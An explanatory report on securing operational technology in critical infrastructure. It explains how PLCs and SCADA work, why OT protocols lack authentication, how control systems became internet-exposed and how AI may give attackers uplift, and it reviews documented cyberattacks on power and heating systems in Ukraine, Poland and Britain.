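# Hardening operational technology in critical infrastructure against AI-enabled cyberattack

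## What is operational technology, and why is it hard to secure?

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes. It opens breakers in electrical substations, doses chlorine at waterworks, holds the pressure in gas pipelines and runs the heating in large buildings. Information technology (IT), by contrast, handles an organisation's office work, such as email, billing and business databases. The main kind of OT is the industrial control system (ICS), the controllers, computers and networks that together run an industrial process. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, lists sixteen sectors that the US government counts as critical infrastructure, from dams and power to food and hospitals, and identifies OT in all of them.

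Much of this equipment was designed before people worried that a stranger might send it commands. Engineers have since linked it to office networks and in some cases left it internet-exposed, so anyone on the public internet can reach it directly. Attackers have found exposed equipment, and AI models that write code and operate computers now give them a new kind of help. Whether an attack cuts off water or power depends on how the equipment works.

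### A tank, a pump and a controller

A town might store its drinking water in a hilltop tank six metres deep, filled by a pump at the foot of the hill. The utility would want to keep the depth between 3 and 5 metres, so that the tank neither overflows nor runs short when the fire brigade opens a hydrant.

A sensor in the tank measures the depth and turns it into an electrical signal, often a current of 4 to 20 milliamperes in proportion to the reading (Wyman, *Consider the Consequences*, 2017). If 4 milliamperes means the tank is empty and 20 means it is full at 6 metres, the depth in metres is 6 × (I − 4) ÷ 16, where I is the current in milliamperes. A current of 12 milliamperes means a depth of 3 metres.

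The signal wire runs to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors, runs a control program and drives pumps, valves or breakers. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PLCBench*, describe the cycle that a PLC repeats, called a scan. The controller reads its inputs, runs its program using those inputs, its stored state and the operator's settings, and sends new commands to the equipment. At the tank, the controller reads 12 milliamperes in one scan, converts that to 3 metres, compares it with the level at which the pump should start, and closes a relay to start the pump. The water rises over later scans, and when the signal reaches 17.3 milliamperes, or 5 metres, the program opens the relay again. Engineers call this a closed loop because the pump changes the level and the level controls the pump. The 3 and 5 metre levels are setpoints, the target values that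 the controller tries to hold.

Operators monitor the process and issue commands through a screen called the human-machine interface (HMI). They could use it to raise the upper setpoint to 5.5 metres, or to switch the pump from automatic to manual control.

A utility has many such loops. One Tennessee water district set out to automate 32 tank and pump stations, each with its own PLC and HMI, according to a project write-up in ManufacturingTomorrow (2021). The program can run the pumps by tank level or by timetable. Utilities can't keep an operator at every site, so they use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), the system through which operators monitor and control equipment spread over a wide area. A server in the control centre polls each site by radio, telephone line, cable or satellite (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as example intervals) and can send back new setpoints. Some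 sites use a remote terminal unit (RTU), which links remote equipment to the control centre and can do much of a PLC's work. A database called a historian stores process readings over time. SCADA is also useful for small towns, where a brief from West Virginia University describes a scheme in which one qualified operator looks after several small treatment systems from a single computer.

Wyman points out that controllers usually keep running if the supervisory layer fails, but operators cannot command anything if the controllers fail. If the radio link to the hilltop is cut, the tank still fills and stops at 5 metres, but the control centre cannot see it happen.

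Engineers commonly draw the parts of an operational technology system as a stack of levels called the Purdue model. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian government cyber security agencies, put sensors and other field devices at level 0, PLCs and RTUs at level 1, HMIs and SCADA at level 2, historians and other site-wide systems at level 3, and the office network at levels 4 and 5.

### Why office security practice does not carry over

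IT departments conventionally rank the confidentiality of information first, then integrity, then availability. For OT, NIST reverses that order and puts safety ahead of all three. For example, a town needs an accurate reading of the depth of its water tank and a working pump more than it needs to keep the depth secret.

This ranking rules out many routine computer security practices. Restarting a faulty machine, which is normal in an office, is usually unacceptable in a plant. Software updates are harder still, because both the vendor and the operator have to test them and the process may have to stop during installation. NIST notes that owners must schedule such outages days or weeks ahead. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which CISA wrote with four other US departments and agencies, warns that even an ordinary network scan for weaknesses may knock an old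 device offline. Strict logins keep out strangers but can also lock out the operator while a tank is overflowing, so CISA treats emergency access as non-negotiable.

Old equipment makes OT harder to secure. NIST estimates that IT components last three to five years and OT components 10 to 15, with some systems lasting past 20. An old controller may lack the memory for encryption, password checks or logging, and its vendor may have stopped issuing fixes. Anti-malware software may not exist for it, and an owner who adds another company's security product without the vendor's approval can lose the vendor's support.

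Control equipment communicates through protocols, which are agreed message formats, and many of them don't verify who sent a message. In *OT Is the Venice of Security Infrastructure*, Peterson (2025) estimates that this is true of more than 90 per cent of the protocols that reach PLCs and similar devices, and stresses that the designers intended it. Anyone with network access to such a controller can send it a properly formatted command, and it will comply. The figure is one specialist's estimate and doesn't come from a survey, but CISA made a similar point in 2026: "Most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption."

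The designers of OT protocols prioritized reliability and uptime, according to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, and mostly built for isolated networks. Secure versions have existed for over two decades, according to CISA guidance of February 2026 that MeriTalk quotes, but few operators use them. Even on some newer equipment that supports them, installers switch them off to simplify integration or keep older devices working.

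Where operators can add protection, CISA generally prefers signing messages to encrypting them. A digital signature lets the receiver check that a command came from the control centre and that nobody altered it on the way. Encryption also hides the contents, but data such as tank levels rarely need to be secret, and encrypting them takes processing time that some systems may not have. If a certificate expires, signed plain-text messages can still get through, while encrypted ones may not.

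If a controller cannot verify who is sending it commands, its security depends on who can reach it. Operational technology security therefore emphasizes segmentation, which means dividing a network into zones and restricting traffic between them, and keeping an air gap, which means having no network connection between a control system and other networks. The US environmental regulator, EPA (2024), cautions water utilities that even an air-gapped system may be vulnerable. Staff still carry memory sticks and laptops between the system and other networks.

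### What an attack can do

MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, distinguishes a dozen outcomes of attacks on control systems. These outcomes can be grouped and roughly ranked.

| Outcome | Meaning | At the water tank |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft | The attacker copies operational information, such as designs or schedules | Someone has the pump station's drawings; the water is unaffected |
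| Loss of view | Operators can no longer see the process | The control-centre screen goes blank; the PLC goes on filling the tank |
| Loss of control | Operators can no longer command the process | Nobody can start or stop the pump remotely, and staff drive out to work it by hand |
| Physical damage | Equipment breaks or property suffers | The pump motor burns out, or the tank spills |
| Harm to the public | People fall ill, suffer injury or go without an essential service | Hydrants run dry, or taps deliver unsafe water |

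An attack need not go through these stages in order. An intruder may change a setpoint while operators keep both view and control, at least until somebody notices. MITRE calls this "manipulation of control" and uses "manipulation of view" for false readings on the operators' screens. MITRE also uses "loss" for lasting effects and "denial" for temporary ones, though "loss" is enough for both for most purposes. A service can also stop without an attack on OT. Zhang, Pal and colleagues, in *(Gen)AI Versus (Gen)AI in Industrial Control Cybersecurity*, cite the Colonial Pipeline case, in which the company shut down its fuel pipelines as a precaution after ransomware struck its IT systems.

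### Why getting in is not enough

An attacker who breaks into an office network causes harm more or less directly, by reading, altering or locking the data. Wyman contrasts this with a plant, where harm has to pass from the control system to the equipment, then to the process, and only then to people and the surrounding community. Something can interrupt it at each step.

*The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) divides a serious attack into two stages. The first is an intrusion that resembles ordinary espionage. In the second, the attackers develop and test a way to affect one particular plant, which requires close knowledge of the process, the engineers' design decisions and the safety arrangements. A long gap may separate the stages, which Assante and Lee consider good news for defenders because it gives them more chances to notice the attack.

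Part of the difficulty of attacking a physical process comes from the controller itself. Zhou and colleagues observe that a PLC may accept a command that has no bearing on the process, its program may overwrite the change, or the change may be too small to sustain any physical condition. Peterson adds that an attacker can affect the process only as far as the controller's existing inputs and outputs allow. If the tank's PLC has no connection to the chlorine dosing, nobody can alter the dose through it.

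Assante and Lee rate crude disruption as much easier than designed manipulation, and Peterson calls putting a PLC out of action trivial. An intruder who is only exploring may even crash fragile equipment by accident. Assante and Lee also acknowledge that an attacker can skip the intrusion stage where control components face the internet. The difficulty they describe therefore protects a well-separated refinery far better than a small utility with an exposed pump controller.

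Wyman argued that staff errors mostly stay small because alarms, automatic cut-offs and relief valves catch them, and that an attacker who disabled some of those protections could turn an ordinary mishap into a serious one. He was responding to an operator who doubted that an attacker could do more damage than the operator and his colleagues already had.

### AI-enabled attacks and uplift

An AI-enabled attack is one in which the attacker uses AI for some part of the work. These attacks differ in how much the AI, rather than a person, decides the next step. In the simplest, a person asks a chatbot to write some code or draft a deceptive email and does the rest by hand. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a system that takes requests in ordinary language and generates a response. In others, the person hands over whole tasks, checks the results and decides what comes next. In the most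 automated, an AI agent carries out many steps alone. In Zhou and colleagues' description of such an agent, the model chooses an action, a surrounding program executes it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next action. This repeats until the agent finishes or reaches a set limit.

(Utilities also use AI themselves, for instance to predict when a pump will need maintenance. Attacks on those systems are a different subject.)

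The term "AI-enabled" covers both a gang that used a chatbot to fix the spelling in an email and one whose AI agent ran the whole intrusion, so it gives little indication of how much the AI mattered. A more useful measure is uplift, which is what an attacker can do with AI beyond what the same attacker could do with other available tools, such as search engines, equipment manuals and attack software already in circulation.

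Suppose novices with a search engine complete a task 10 per cent of the time, and novices who also have an AI model complete it 30 per cent of the time. The uplift is 20 percentage points. Experts who already succeed 90 per cent of the time could gain at most 10 points from the same model, although they might work much faster. Uplift therefore depends on the attacker and the task as well as the model. A test in which an agent completes a task alone shows what the agent can do, but measuring uplift requires comparing people's results with and without the model.

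Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that generative AI would let people with little expertise launch sophisticated attacks on control systems, and would make attacks in general faster and more numerous. Much of their case extrapolates from earlier incidents by asking what the attackers could have done faster with AI. The effect on OT depends heavily on which stage of an attack AI speeds up. Better phishing emails help with the intrusion, which attackers have long managed without AI. If AI helped them understand an unfamiliar industrial process, it would ease the stage that Assante and Lee considered the hard one.

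## How did control systems come to be connected to the internet?

An attacker can skip the intrusion stage only where control equipment can be reached from the internet, and in the first decades of SCADA none of it could. Utilities connected their control systems to outside networks step by step, mostly to save money and labour. Each step also removed some protection, often one that nobody had designed on purpose.

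### Panels, telephone lines and radio

A pump station of the 1960s largely ran itself. A panel of hardwired relays, which are electrically operated switches, started or stopped the pump according to the local flow or pressure. The utility sent someone to the station to find out what was happening there. ProcessOnline's *From telemetry to the enterprise* (2008), a trade history, estimates that a typical water utility in the 1970s kept six to eight operators on the road continuously. They called in readings, and colleagues updated a wall display by hand.

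Utilities replaced the trucks partly to save on wages and energy costs. A utility could move its pumping to cheaper off-peak hours only if somebody could monitor all the stations at once.

The first links were leased telephone lines, with one pair of wires for each signal. In the water sector, according to Wastewater Digest's *A History of SCADA for the Water Sector*, the earliest alarms reported only whether a station was OK, so someone had to drive out to learn what had gone wrong. Leasing so many wires was expensive, so utilities turned to radio in the 1970s, but licensed frequencies were scarce in cities. Digital signalling eased the shortage by letting one line or frequency carry many readings. It also made remote control practical, whereas earlier links had mostly collected data.

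The central computers of this period exchanged messages only with field equipment, often in formats that each manufacturer had devised for its own products, according to the National Communications System's *Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) Systems* (2004), a US government history. An outsider needed access to the wire, or a radio within range, and then had to work out the format. Dial-up links were more vulnerable. Where hourly readings were enough, the control centre telephoned the site over an ordinary line, and a stranger could call the same number. Nextgov's *GAO sees threats to industrial systems* (2004) lists dial-up modems among the insecure connections that worried federal auditors.

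### Ethernet and the office network

The next generation of SCADA split the work among several smaller computers on a local network that could not reach beyond the building. The generation after that used the Internet Protocol (IP), the common addressing scheme that lets separate networks exchange data, so the control centre could communicate with field equipment over the same kind of network that carried email.

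GAO (2004), the US Congress's audit office, attributed the change to lower costs and better performance, since standard computers and software were cheaper than one manufacturer's special equipment. The National Communications System added that a utility that put its operator screens on the office network did not have to pay for a second network, and could feed its readings straight into spreadsheets, work schedules and models of the water system. It also noted that the utility could spread its control centre across two sites and survive the loss of either. Jenkins, Dolezilek and colleagues (2006) describe in *Case Study* how new Ethernet and serial networks replaced the radios and leased-line modems of an electrical substation system in Mesa, Arizona.

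GAO observed that proprietary equipment had been hard to understand and therefore hard to hack. Windows and the internet protocols had well-known weaknesses, and anyone could download tools to exploit them.

The office connection also gave intruders a route into the control system. A control-room computer that logs readings to an office database needs a constant connection to that database, and the National Communications System pointed out that the same path leads from the office back to the control room and eventually to the field devices. A town may still own a private line to its hilltop tank, but the line gives little protection once an intruder controls the computer at the control-room end.

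### Old protocols on shared networks

Manufacturers often kept their old message formats and wrapped them in internet packets. Modbus, which Modicon introduced in 1979, is the most widespread industrial protocol adapted this way.

On the original wire, one central computer polled the field devices in turn. Each message specified which device it was for and what that device should report or do. It needed no proof of who sent it, because only the central computer issued commands on that wire. Wrapping the message in a network packet adds a delivery address but no proof of the sender. The controller still acts on the message inside, so any machine that can get a packet to that address can now send it commands.

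The field device also has little information for checking a request. It holds a list of numbered points, and only the central station's database records that a certain point on device 27 is a circuit breaker. Unless an engineer has programmed limits into the device, it cannot distinguish a harmful value from a useful one.

Utilities also kept older equipment in service by attaching converters that link a serial cable to an IP network. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026) reports that these converters often ship with a default password or none. Umbelino works for Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for exposed equipment. He also reports that most North American water and electric utilities still run DNP3, the region's main protocol, without authentication.

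### Copper retirement, cellular modems and the cloud

Some utilities kept their private telephone circuits, but the carriers no longer want to provide them. DCB's *Optimizing SCADA Network Communications* explains that leased analogue lines often cost the phone company more to maintain than they earn. Electric Energy Online reports that lease costs are rising and that utilities are receiving notices that service will end. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, found that utilities must move off these lines. According to the consultancy West Monroe (2021), carriers typically give only a few months' notice before disconnecting a circuit, and the letter may go to a billing address where nobody understands it.

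The US telecommunications regulator, the FCC (2025), has made copper lines easier to retire by letting carriers use streamlined procedures more often when they discontinue old services over them. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a policy group that favours faster retirement, complains that California's rules still require AT&T to keep its copper network running. The engineering firm Burns & McDonnell reports that many equipment makers are cutting support for serial hardware, which adds to the pressure to retire the lines.

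A utility that loses a copper line can replace it without using the public internet. Control Global's *Continuing evolution of SCADA* lists private 5G networks and satellite links among the modern replacements, and a utility can also lay its own fibre. But many sites are small and unstaffed. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), from another company that scans the internet, names substations, pump houses and remote wells as places where a cellular connection may be the best or only option.

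A cellular modem connects the equipment behind it through a mobile carrier. If the carrier assigns the modem a public address and no firewall blocks access, anyone on the internet can reach the controller. A private circuit would confine that traffic to one line, but the security of a cellular link depends on how it is configured. Many of the PLCs that attackers reached in US water systems in July 2026 were connected directly to cellular modems with no firewall or gateway, according to *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026).

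Vendors also wanted remote access so that their technicians could diagnose faults without traveling. GAO's 2004 diagram of a typical control system already showed modems at the remote stations and outside parties, possibly including vendors and business partners.

Cloud services extend the same arrangement. Umbelino describes controllers that send data directly to cloud platforms and have their own web servers and remote-login services alongside the industrial protocols. A controller that only sends readings out need not accept connections from outside, so a cloud link does not necessarily expose it. The added web and login services are a bigger concern because each can have its own flaws and a forgotten password.

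### How real was the air gap?

People often use the term "air gap" loosely, for a system behind a firewall or one that its managers merely believe to be separate.

By 2004, control systems were often less isolated than their operators believed. The National Communications System wrote that SCADA administrators often mistakenly thought their separate industrial networks kept them safe from outside attack. They saw private lines and unusual protocols running to the field devices and overlooked the database connection to the office. GAO likewise found that enterprises often integrated their control systems with their business networks. Both were specialists' descriptions without counts. They show that supposedly separate networks were connected often enough to alarm government reviewers, but they don't give the proportion of air gaps that were real.

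Internet scans cannot measure that proportion either, because they detect only equipment that responds directly from a public address. If a refinery's control network connects to the internet through its office network, scans do not show its controllers as exposed, even though the refinery has no air gap.

Owners are better placed to check, but few have the means. Umbelino reports that fewer than 10 per cent of OT networks worldwide have network monitoring. Without it, an owner may not notice a connection that somebody added after the original drawings were made. After the July attacks, CISA (2026) advised even water organisations with mature security programmes to verify their external connections, because the attackers were using modems that might not appear in any records.

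### How many controllers face the internet?

Scanning companies count exposed equipment by trying to connect to public internet addresses and recording those that respond in an industrial protocol. Censys and Bitsight run such scans worldwide. Other counts are narrower. Team Cymru's *Industrial Cybersecurity Risks from Internet-Exposed ICS Devices* tracked selected makes of equipment over a month, VPN Central's *Censys warns 5,219 Rockwell and Allen-Bradley PLCs are exposed* reports a Censys search for one manufacturer's devices, and Comparitech's *Critical Infrastructure at Risk* looked only for Modbus devices.

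| Source | What it counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | Hosts running industrial control services | Average, early 2026 | About 134,000 |
| Umbelino | Addresses responding in any of 15 industrial protocols | Monthly, 2025 | About 180,000 |
| Team Cymru | Addresses of Rockwell equipment | January 2026 | 6,653 |
| VPN Central, citing Censys | Hosts identified as Rockwell equipment | Spring 2026 | 5,219 |
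| Comparitech | Suspected industrial devices using Modbus | One scan | 179 |

Censys found over 40,000 exposed hosts in the United States, 32 per cent of the world total and about as many as in all of Europe. Turkey had the second most, with fewer than 10,000. Europe's share fell from 36.5 per cent in 2024 to 32 per cent in early 2026, and France, Italy and Belgium accounted for about 85 per cent of that decline. Censys suggests that new European security rules may have helped but says that it cannot establish the cause from its data.

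Raw totals make small countries look better than large ones, so Umbelino divided each country's count by its industrial energy use. By his figures, Portugal had 1,100 exposures and used 86 terawatt-hours, or about 13 exposures per terawatt-hour. The United Kingdom had 2,600 exposures and used 814 terawatt-hours, or about 3 per terawatt-hour. Lithuania had by far the highest rate. He calls the measure a coarse proxy, because a few steelworks can use as much energy as thousands of light factories that have far more controllers between them.

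Figures by sector are much less reliable. A scan identifies the protocol and the network but usually not the owner, so nobody can reliably divide the 134,000 into water, power and manufacturing. Censys' *Research Report* (2024) attempted a rough split of 40,000 exposed US devices. More than half appeared to control building systems such as heating and lighting, and about 18,000 were more likely to be industrial.

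The choice of protocols explains part of the gap between the totals. Umbelino's figure for most of 2025 was about 170,000 with the 13 protocols from his previous study, and about 180,000 with two more added. Changing addresses also contribute to the gap. If a modem gets a new address every week, the one pump behind it adds four or five to a monthly total of unique addresses and as many as 52 to a yearly one. Umbelino abandoned yearly totals for this reason. The same effect may explain why Team Cymru found more Rockwell addresses in a month than Censys found hosts.

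Scans also pick up honeypots, decoys that researchers and defenders set up to look like real controllers. Umbelino removes those he can recognise and accepts that some remain. Comparitech's count of 179 is too far below the others for decoys or a change in the number of exposed devices to explain the gap, since Modbus and one building-management protocol make up about half of Umbelino's 180,000. Comparitech probably used a much stricter definition of an industrial device or ran a much smaller scan.

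The trend is less certain than a single company's figures suggest. Censys reports a rise of about 4 per cent from 129,000 hosts in 2024, but SecurityWeek's *ICS Security* reported a Censys total of more than 145,000 for that year. The two totals for 2024 differ by about 16,000, roughly three times the growth Censys has measured since. Umbelino's count peaked in January 2025 and then levelled off. The safest reading is that exposure has stayed roughly flat at well over 100,000 addresses.

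It is unclear how many of these could cause harm, because some exposed controllers only monitor equipment. In the 2026 water attacks, the impact depended partly on whether the PLC monitored equipment or controlled it, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). However, Pogorelec's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of the hosts Censys found also run an ordinary IT service, so an intruder may not need to understand the industrial protocol.

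### How an integrator can expose a utility

Many utilities hire an integrator, a contractor that selects, installs and programs control equipment. Suppose one installs the controller at the town's hilltop tank. The old telephone line is being discontinued, so the integrator adds a cellular modem, which also lets its engineers fix problems from their office. The town approves the work once the tank fills and the control room screen works.

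The town can't tell from how the tank runs that the modem accepts connections from strangers. If the town pays for a security scan, the scan covers the addresses the town knows it has and misses the modem, whose address belongs to the mobile carrier. CISA warned in July 2026 that modems installed by operators, vendors or integrators may go undocumented and fall outside such scans.

An outside researcher who finds the controller can't easily warn the town either. About 70 per cent of the exposed hosts that Censys counts are on consumer and mobile networks, where registration records list the carrier rather than the owner. Pogorelec reports that Verizon's cellular network has 10 per cent of all exposed hosts and 27.5 per cent of exposed operator screens. The carrier has no authority over how the controller is set up, and the utility may never hear that it is exposed, but an attacker can change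 its settings without knowing who owns it.

An integrator can also set up many towns' systems the same way. Umbelino gives the example of a contractor that installs identical controllers at twenty customer sites, all with the same password. In July 2026, the FBI and EPA noticed that several victims had similar network set-ups from third parties. A town might think its tank is too obscure to attract an attacker, without knowing that a neighbour with the same configuration has already had a break-in.

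Umbelino wants internet providers to look for exposed control equipment on their networks and notify the customers. The provider at least has a billing record for each line, but if the integrator pays for the modem, the warning will go to the integrator.

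## What have cyberattacks on power and energy systems done?

Cyberattacks have cut off electricity to the public on three publicly documented occasions, all in Ukraine. In the two outages with known durations, power returned within about six hours. A later attack left part of Lviv without heating for nearly two days. Attackers have since damaged control equipment or stopped generators in Poland and Britain, but no customers lost supply.

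| Date and place | Physical effect | Who lost supply | Duration | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015, three Ukrainian regions | Substation breakers opened | About 225,000 customers | One to six hours | Russian military intelligence, in US criminal charges |
| December 2016, Kyiv | A transmission substation went dead | About a fifth of the city's demand | 75 minutes | The same |
| April 2022, Ukraine | Officials say they stopped the attack | Nobody, officially | None, officially | Russian military intelligence, according to Ukraine |
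| October 2022, Ukraine | Substation breakers opened | Not public | Not public | The same, according to private analysts |
| January 2024, Lviv | Heating controllers malfunctioned | Over 600 apartment buildings | Nearly two days | No named group |
| December 2025, Polish wind and solar farms | Grid companies lost view and control | Nobody | Generation continued | A Russian state group, but analysts disagree on which |
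| December 2025, smaller Polish heat and power plant | A steam turbine stopped | Nobody | Brief | The same campaign |
| July 2026, Britain | A small generator stopped | Nobody | Four days, according to the press | Iran-linked, according to the press |

### Ukraine in 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, and the three attacks began within half an hour of one another, according to a February 2016 alert from the US Department of Homeland Security.

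The intruders had got in months earlier through deceptive emails to office staff. They stole passwords and used the companies' remote-access connections to reach the control network. Assante and Lee, who had recently published their two-stage model of such attacks, analysed the case in 2016 with Tim Conway. They judged that the attackers' greatest strength was their patient study of each company's systems rather than their software.

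The attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They wiped computers, flooded a call centre with phone calls so that customers could not report faults, and ruined the software in the serial-to-network converters that linked the control centres to the substations. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which restored power within one to six hours. Two months later, the companies were still running their grids with limited remote control.

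Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, a transmission substation outside Kyiv lost power. The outage cut about 200 megawatts of load, roughly a fifth of the capital's demand at that hour. Staff at Ukrenergo, the state company that runs the high-voltage grid, switched to manual control and restored full supply in 75 minutes.

In 2015, people operated the breakers remotely, but in 2016 malicious software sent the commands automatically. Joe Slowik of the security company Dragos argued in 2019 that the attackers also meant to damage equipment as staff restored power, but that this part of the attack failed. He based this on the software and logs, since no equipment broke. If he is right, the attackers wanted to do far more harm than the 75-minute outage they caused.

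In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over a series of attacks, including those that caused both blackouts. Security companies call the officers' unit Sandworm. No court has tested the charges, but Ukraine, several Western governments and private analysts reached the same conclusion.

### Ukraine since the 2022 invasion

In April 2022, Ukraine's computer emergency response team announced that it had stopped an attack on a regional power company. The attackers had set their software to disconnect substations on the evening of 8 April. A deputy energy minister estimated that two million people would have lost power if the attack had succeeded. MIT Technology Review then reported that an earlier Ukrainian document, shared with foreign partners, described nine substations as temporarily switched off. Ukrainian officials called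 that document preliminary. Whether the attack briefly switched off any substations remains disputed, but nobody has documented a wide outage.

Another attempt succeeded on 10 October 2022, the day of a mass missile attack on Ukraine's infrastructure. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported a year later that Sandworm had opened breakers at a Ukrainian substation that day and wiped computers on the victim's office network two days later. Mandiant did not name the utility or say how many people lost power or for how long. The timing suggests coordination with the missile strikes, but Mandiant could not confirm it.

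In January 2024, a cyberattack on a heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, cut off heat to more than 600 apartment buildings in sub-zero weather. Like many Ukrainian cities, Lviv heats apartment blocks with hot water from central plants. Dragos reported that the attackers sent commands to the company's controllers, which then gave false measurements and ran the system incorrectly. Repairs took almost two days. The attackers had probably entered about nine months earlier through an internet-facing router that was not adequately separated from the controllers. Dragos did not attribute the attack to any known group.

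### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, cyberattacks hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, compares the attacks to arson because the attackers demanded no ransom and aimed only to destroy.

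At the farms, the attackers entered through internet-facing remote-access devices that required only a password. Much of the equipment behind them still had its factory passwords. The attackers disabled the RTUs that connected each site to the grid company and wiped data on some HMI computers. The grid companies could no longer monitor or control the farms, but the turbines and panels kept generating.

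CERT Polska warns that the attackers also had enough access to interrupt generation, but calculates that losing all 30 sites at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. At some farms, the HMI computers survived because they had a different password from the one the attackers knew, and the attackers failed to guess it.

CISA issued an alert, *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, on 10 February 2026. According to the text CyberScoop quotes, farms kept producing, but the system operator "could not control or monitor them by their intended design." CISA also urged operators to change default passwords immediately and to require integrators to do the same.

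Intruders had been active at the large heat and power plant for months, stealing data and looking for systems with "scada" in their names. When they launched data-wiping software on 29 December, the plant's security software detected files changing and stopped the damage on more than 100 machines. A second attempt the same day also failed.

In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed another victim, a smaller heat and power plant that serves about 50,000 residents. There the attackers did reach the physical process, and at about 7 a.m. they stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system that supplied the plant. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that operators began recovery at about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network. The operators reset the controllers and reloaded backup copies of their programs. The stoppage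 was brief, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity, but the reset erased logs that investigators needed.

Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant that day, so its owner assumed one of their engineers had made a mistake. The owner reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it already knew about the other attacks. It took more than three months to reconstruct what had happened.

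The attackers had come in through a private mobile network, which the local grid company used to communicate with remote sites. They had already broken into a wind farm on that network, and the network's configuration let devices at one customer's site connect to devices at another's. The plant's controller was not exposed to the internet, so an internet scan would have missed it. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack by this route, but its surveys found that the same configuration is common in Poland. It recommends blocking connections between devices on such networks and trusting the networks no more than the public internet.

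Attribution is less settled than it is for the Ukrainian blackouts. CERT Polska found that the servers and hijacked routers used in the attack largely matched those of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which The Hacker News (2026) describes as linked to the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service. The security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the attack with moderate confidence to a different group, which Rescana's *CERT Polska Report* identifies as Sandworm. CERT Polska found the similarities to Sandworm's older software too general to support attribution, but it could not rule out that Sandworm took part. Both groups work for the Russian state, so the dispute is over which agency was responsible.

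### Britain, July 2026

The Telegraph reported in August 2026 that hackers affiliated with the Iranian regime had shut down a small British power plant for four days in July. The newspaper believed this was the first time hackers had stopped a British power plant, according to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (2026).

Officials have confirmed much less. A government spokesperson acknowledged an incident at "a small-scale energy generator" and said the wider energy system was never at risk. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, confirmed that it was a cyber incident. Envirotec's *Iran-linked cyber attack reportedly shuts UK energy generator for four days* (2026) quotes him as saying "nobody lost power" and that the generator was "tiny". The government has not formally blamed Iran or anyone else, so the Iranian link rests on press sources.

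Neither the government nor the National Cyber Security Centre has named the plant or explained how the attackers got in, so outsiders cannot tell whether the attackers stopped the generator or its owner switched it off as a precaution. It is also unclear whether the same people attacked US water utilities that month, though Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Axios that he had medium confidence in a link (*AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, 2026).

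The Financial Times described the site as a peaker plant, which runs only when demand is high or the wind is low. Many such plants run for a few hours a week, so the site may have lost very little generation in its four days offline. *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) quotes an adviser who thought four days might even be a quick recovery, depending on the scale of the attack.

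Small generators may also attract attackers who care more about publicity than about how much power they cut off. In December 2026, the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that CyberAv3ngers, an Iran-linked group, had begun a new campaign against the energy sector, according to *U.S. energy utilities in crosshairs of Iran-linked hackers* (Geller, 2026). Experts hold the group responsible for earlier attacks on US water utilities.

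### Why power returned faster than control

A breaker still works after an attacker opens it, so workers can close it again once they reach it and confirm that the line is safe. This let Ukrainian crews restore power in hours even though they could not trust their computers.

Repairing damaged control equipment takes longer than restoring power. The utility must replace or reprogram each RTU or converter, often at an unstaffed site, and run the process by hand in the meantime. Ukraine's distribution companies restored power the same night but worked with limited control for months. Loss of control can also become more serious if something else goes wrong, such as a storm that brings down lines while operators cannot see which ones have failed.

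Manual recovery depends on having enough people who know the equipment. A company that has cut its field staff since connecting its remote sites might recover more slowly than the Ukrainians did. Recovery at the smaller Polish plant depended on having a usable backup of each controller's program, which is cheaper than keeping enough field staff.

Cyberattacks can destroy physical equipment. The Stuxnet malware wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, and the Triton attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant reached the system meant to prevent accidents. No publicly known cyberattack has done comparable physical damage to an electricity grid.

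### Why a long, wide blackout is harder to cause

Grid operators keep spare generating capacity ready so that the grid can suddenly lose its largest power station or an important line without collapsing. If a grid carries 20,000 megawatts and keeps 1,000 in reserve, the reserve could cover the loss of thirty 20-megawatt wind farms, which together produce 600 megawatts. A source told the Telegraph that the British generator was "less than a rounding error" compared with the grid's capacity.

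Disconnecting a substation blacks out the customers who depend on it. A wider outage usually requires a cascade, in which each failure overloads other lines until they disconnect too. Protective relays, the devices that cut off a faulty line or transformer, contain most faults because they act locally, without instructions from the control centre. Transmission networks also have alternative paths for power.

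A local fault can cascade into a widespread blackout even without an attack. In August 2003, overloaded power lines in Ohio sagged into trees while a software fault had silenced the alarms in the local utility's control room. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, though it returned to most customers within two days. The case is the best reason to take a loss of view seriously, since operators who don't know about a local fault can't stop it from spreading.

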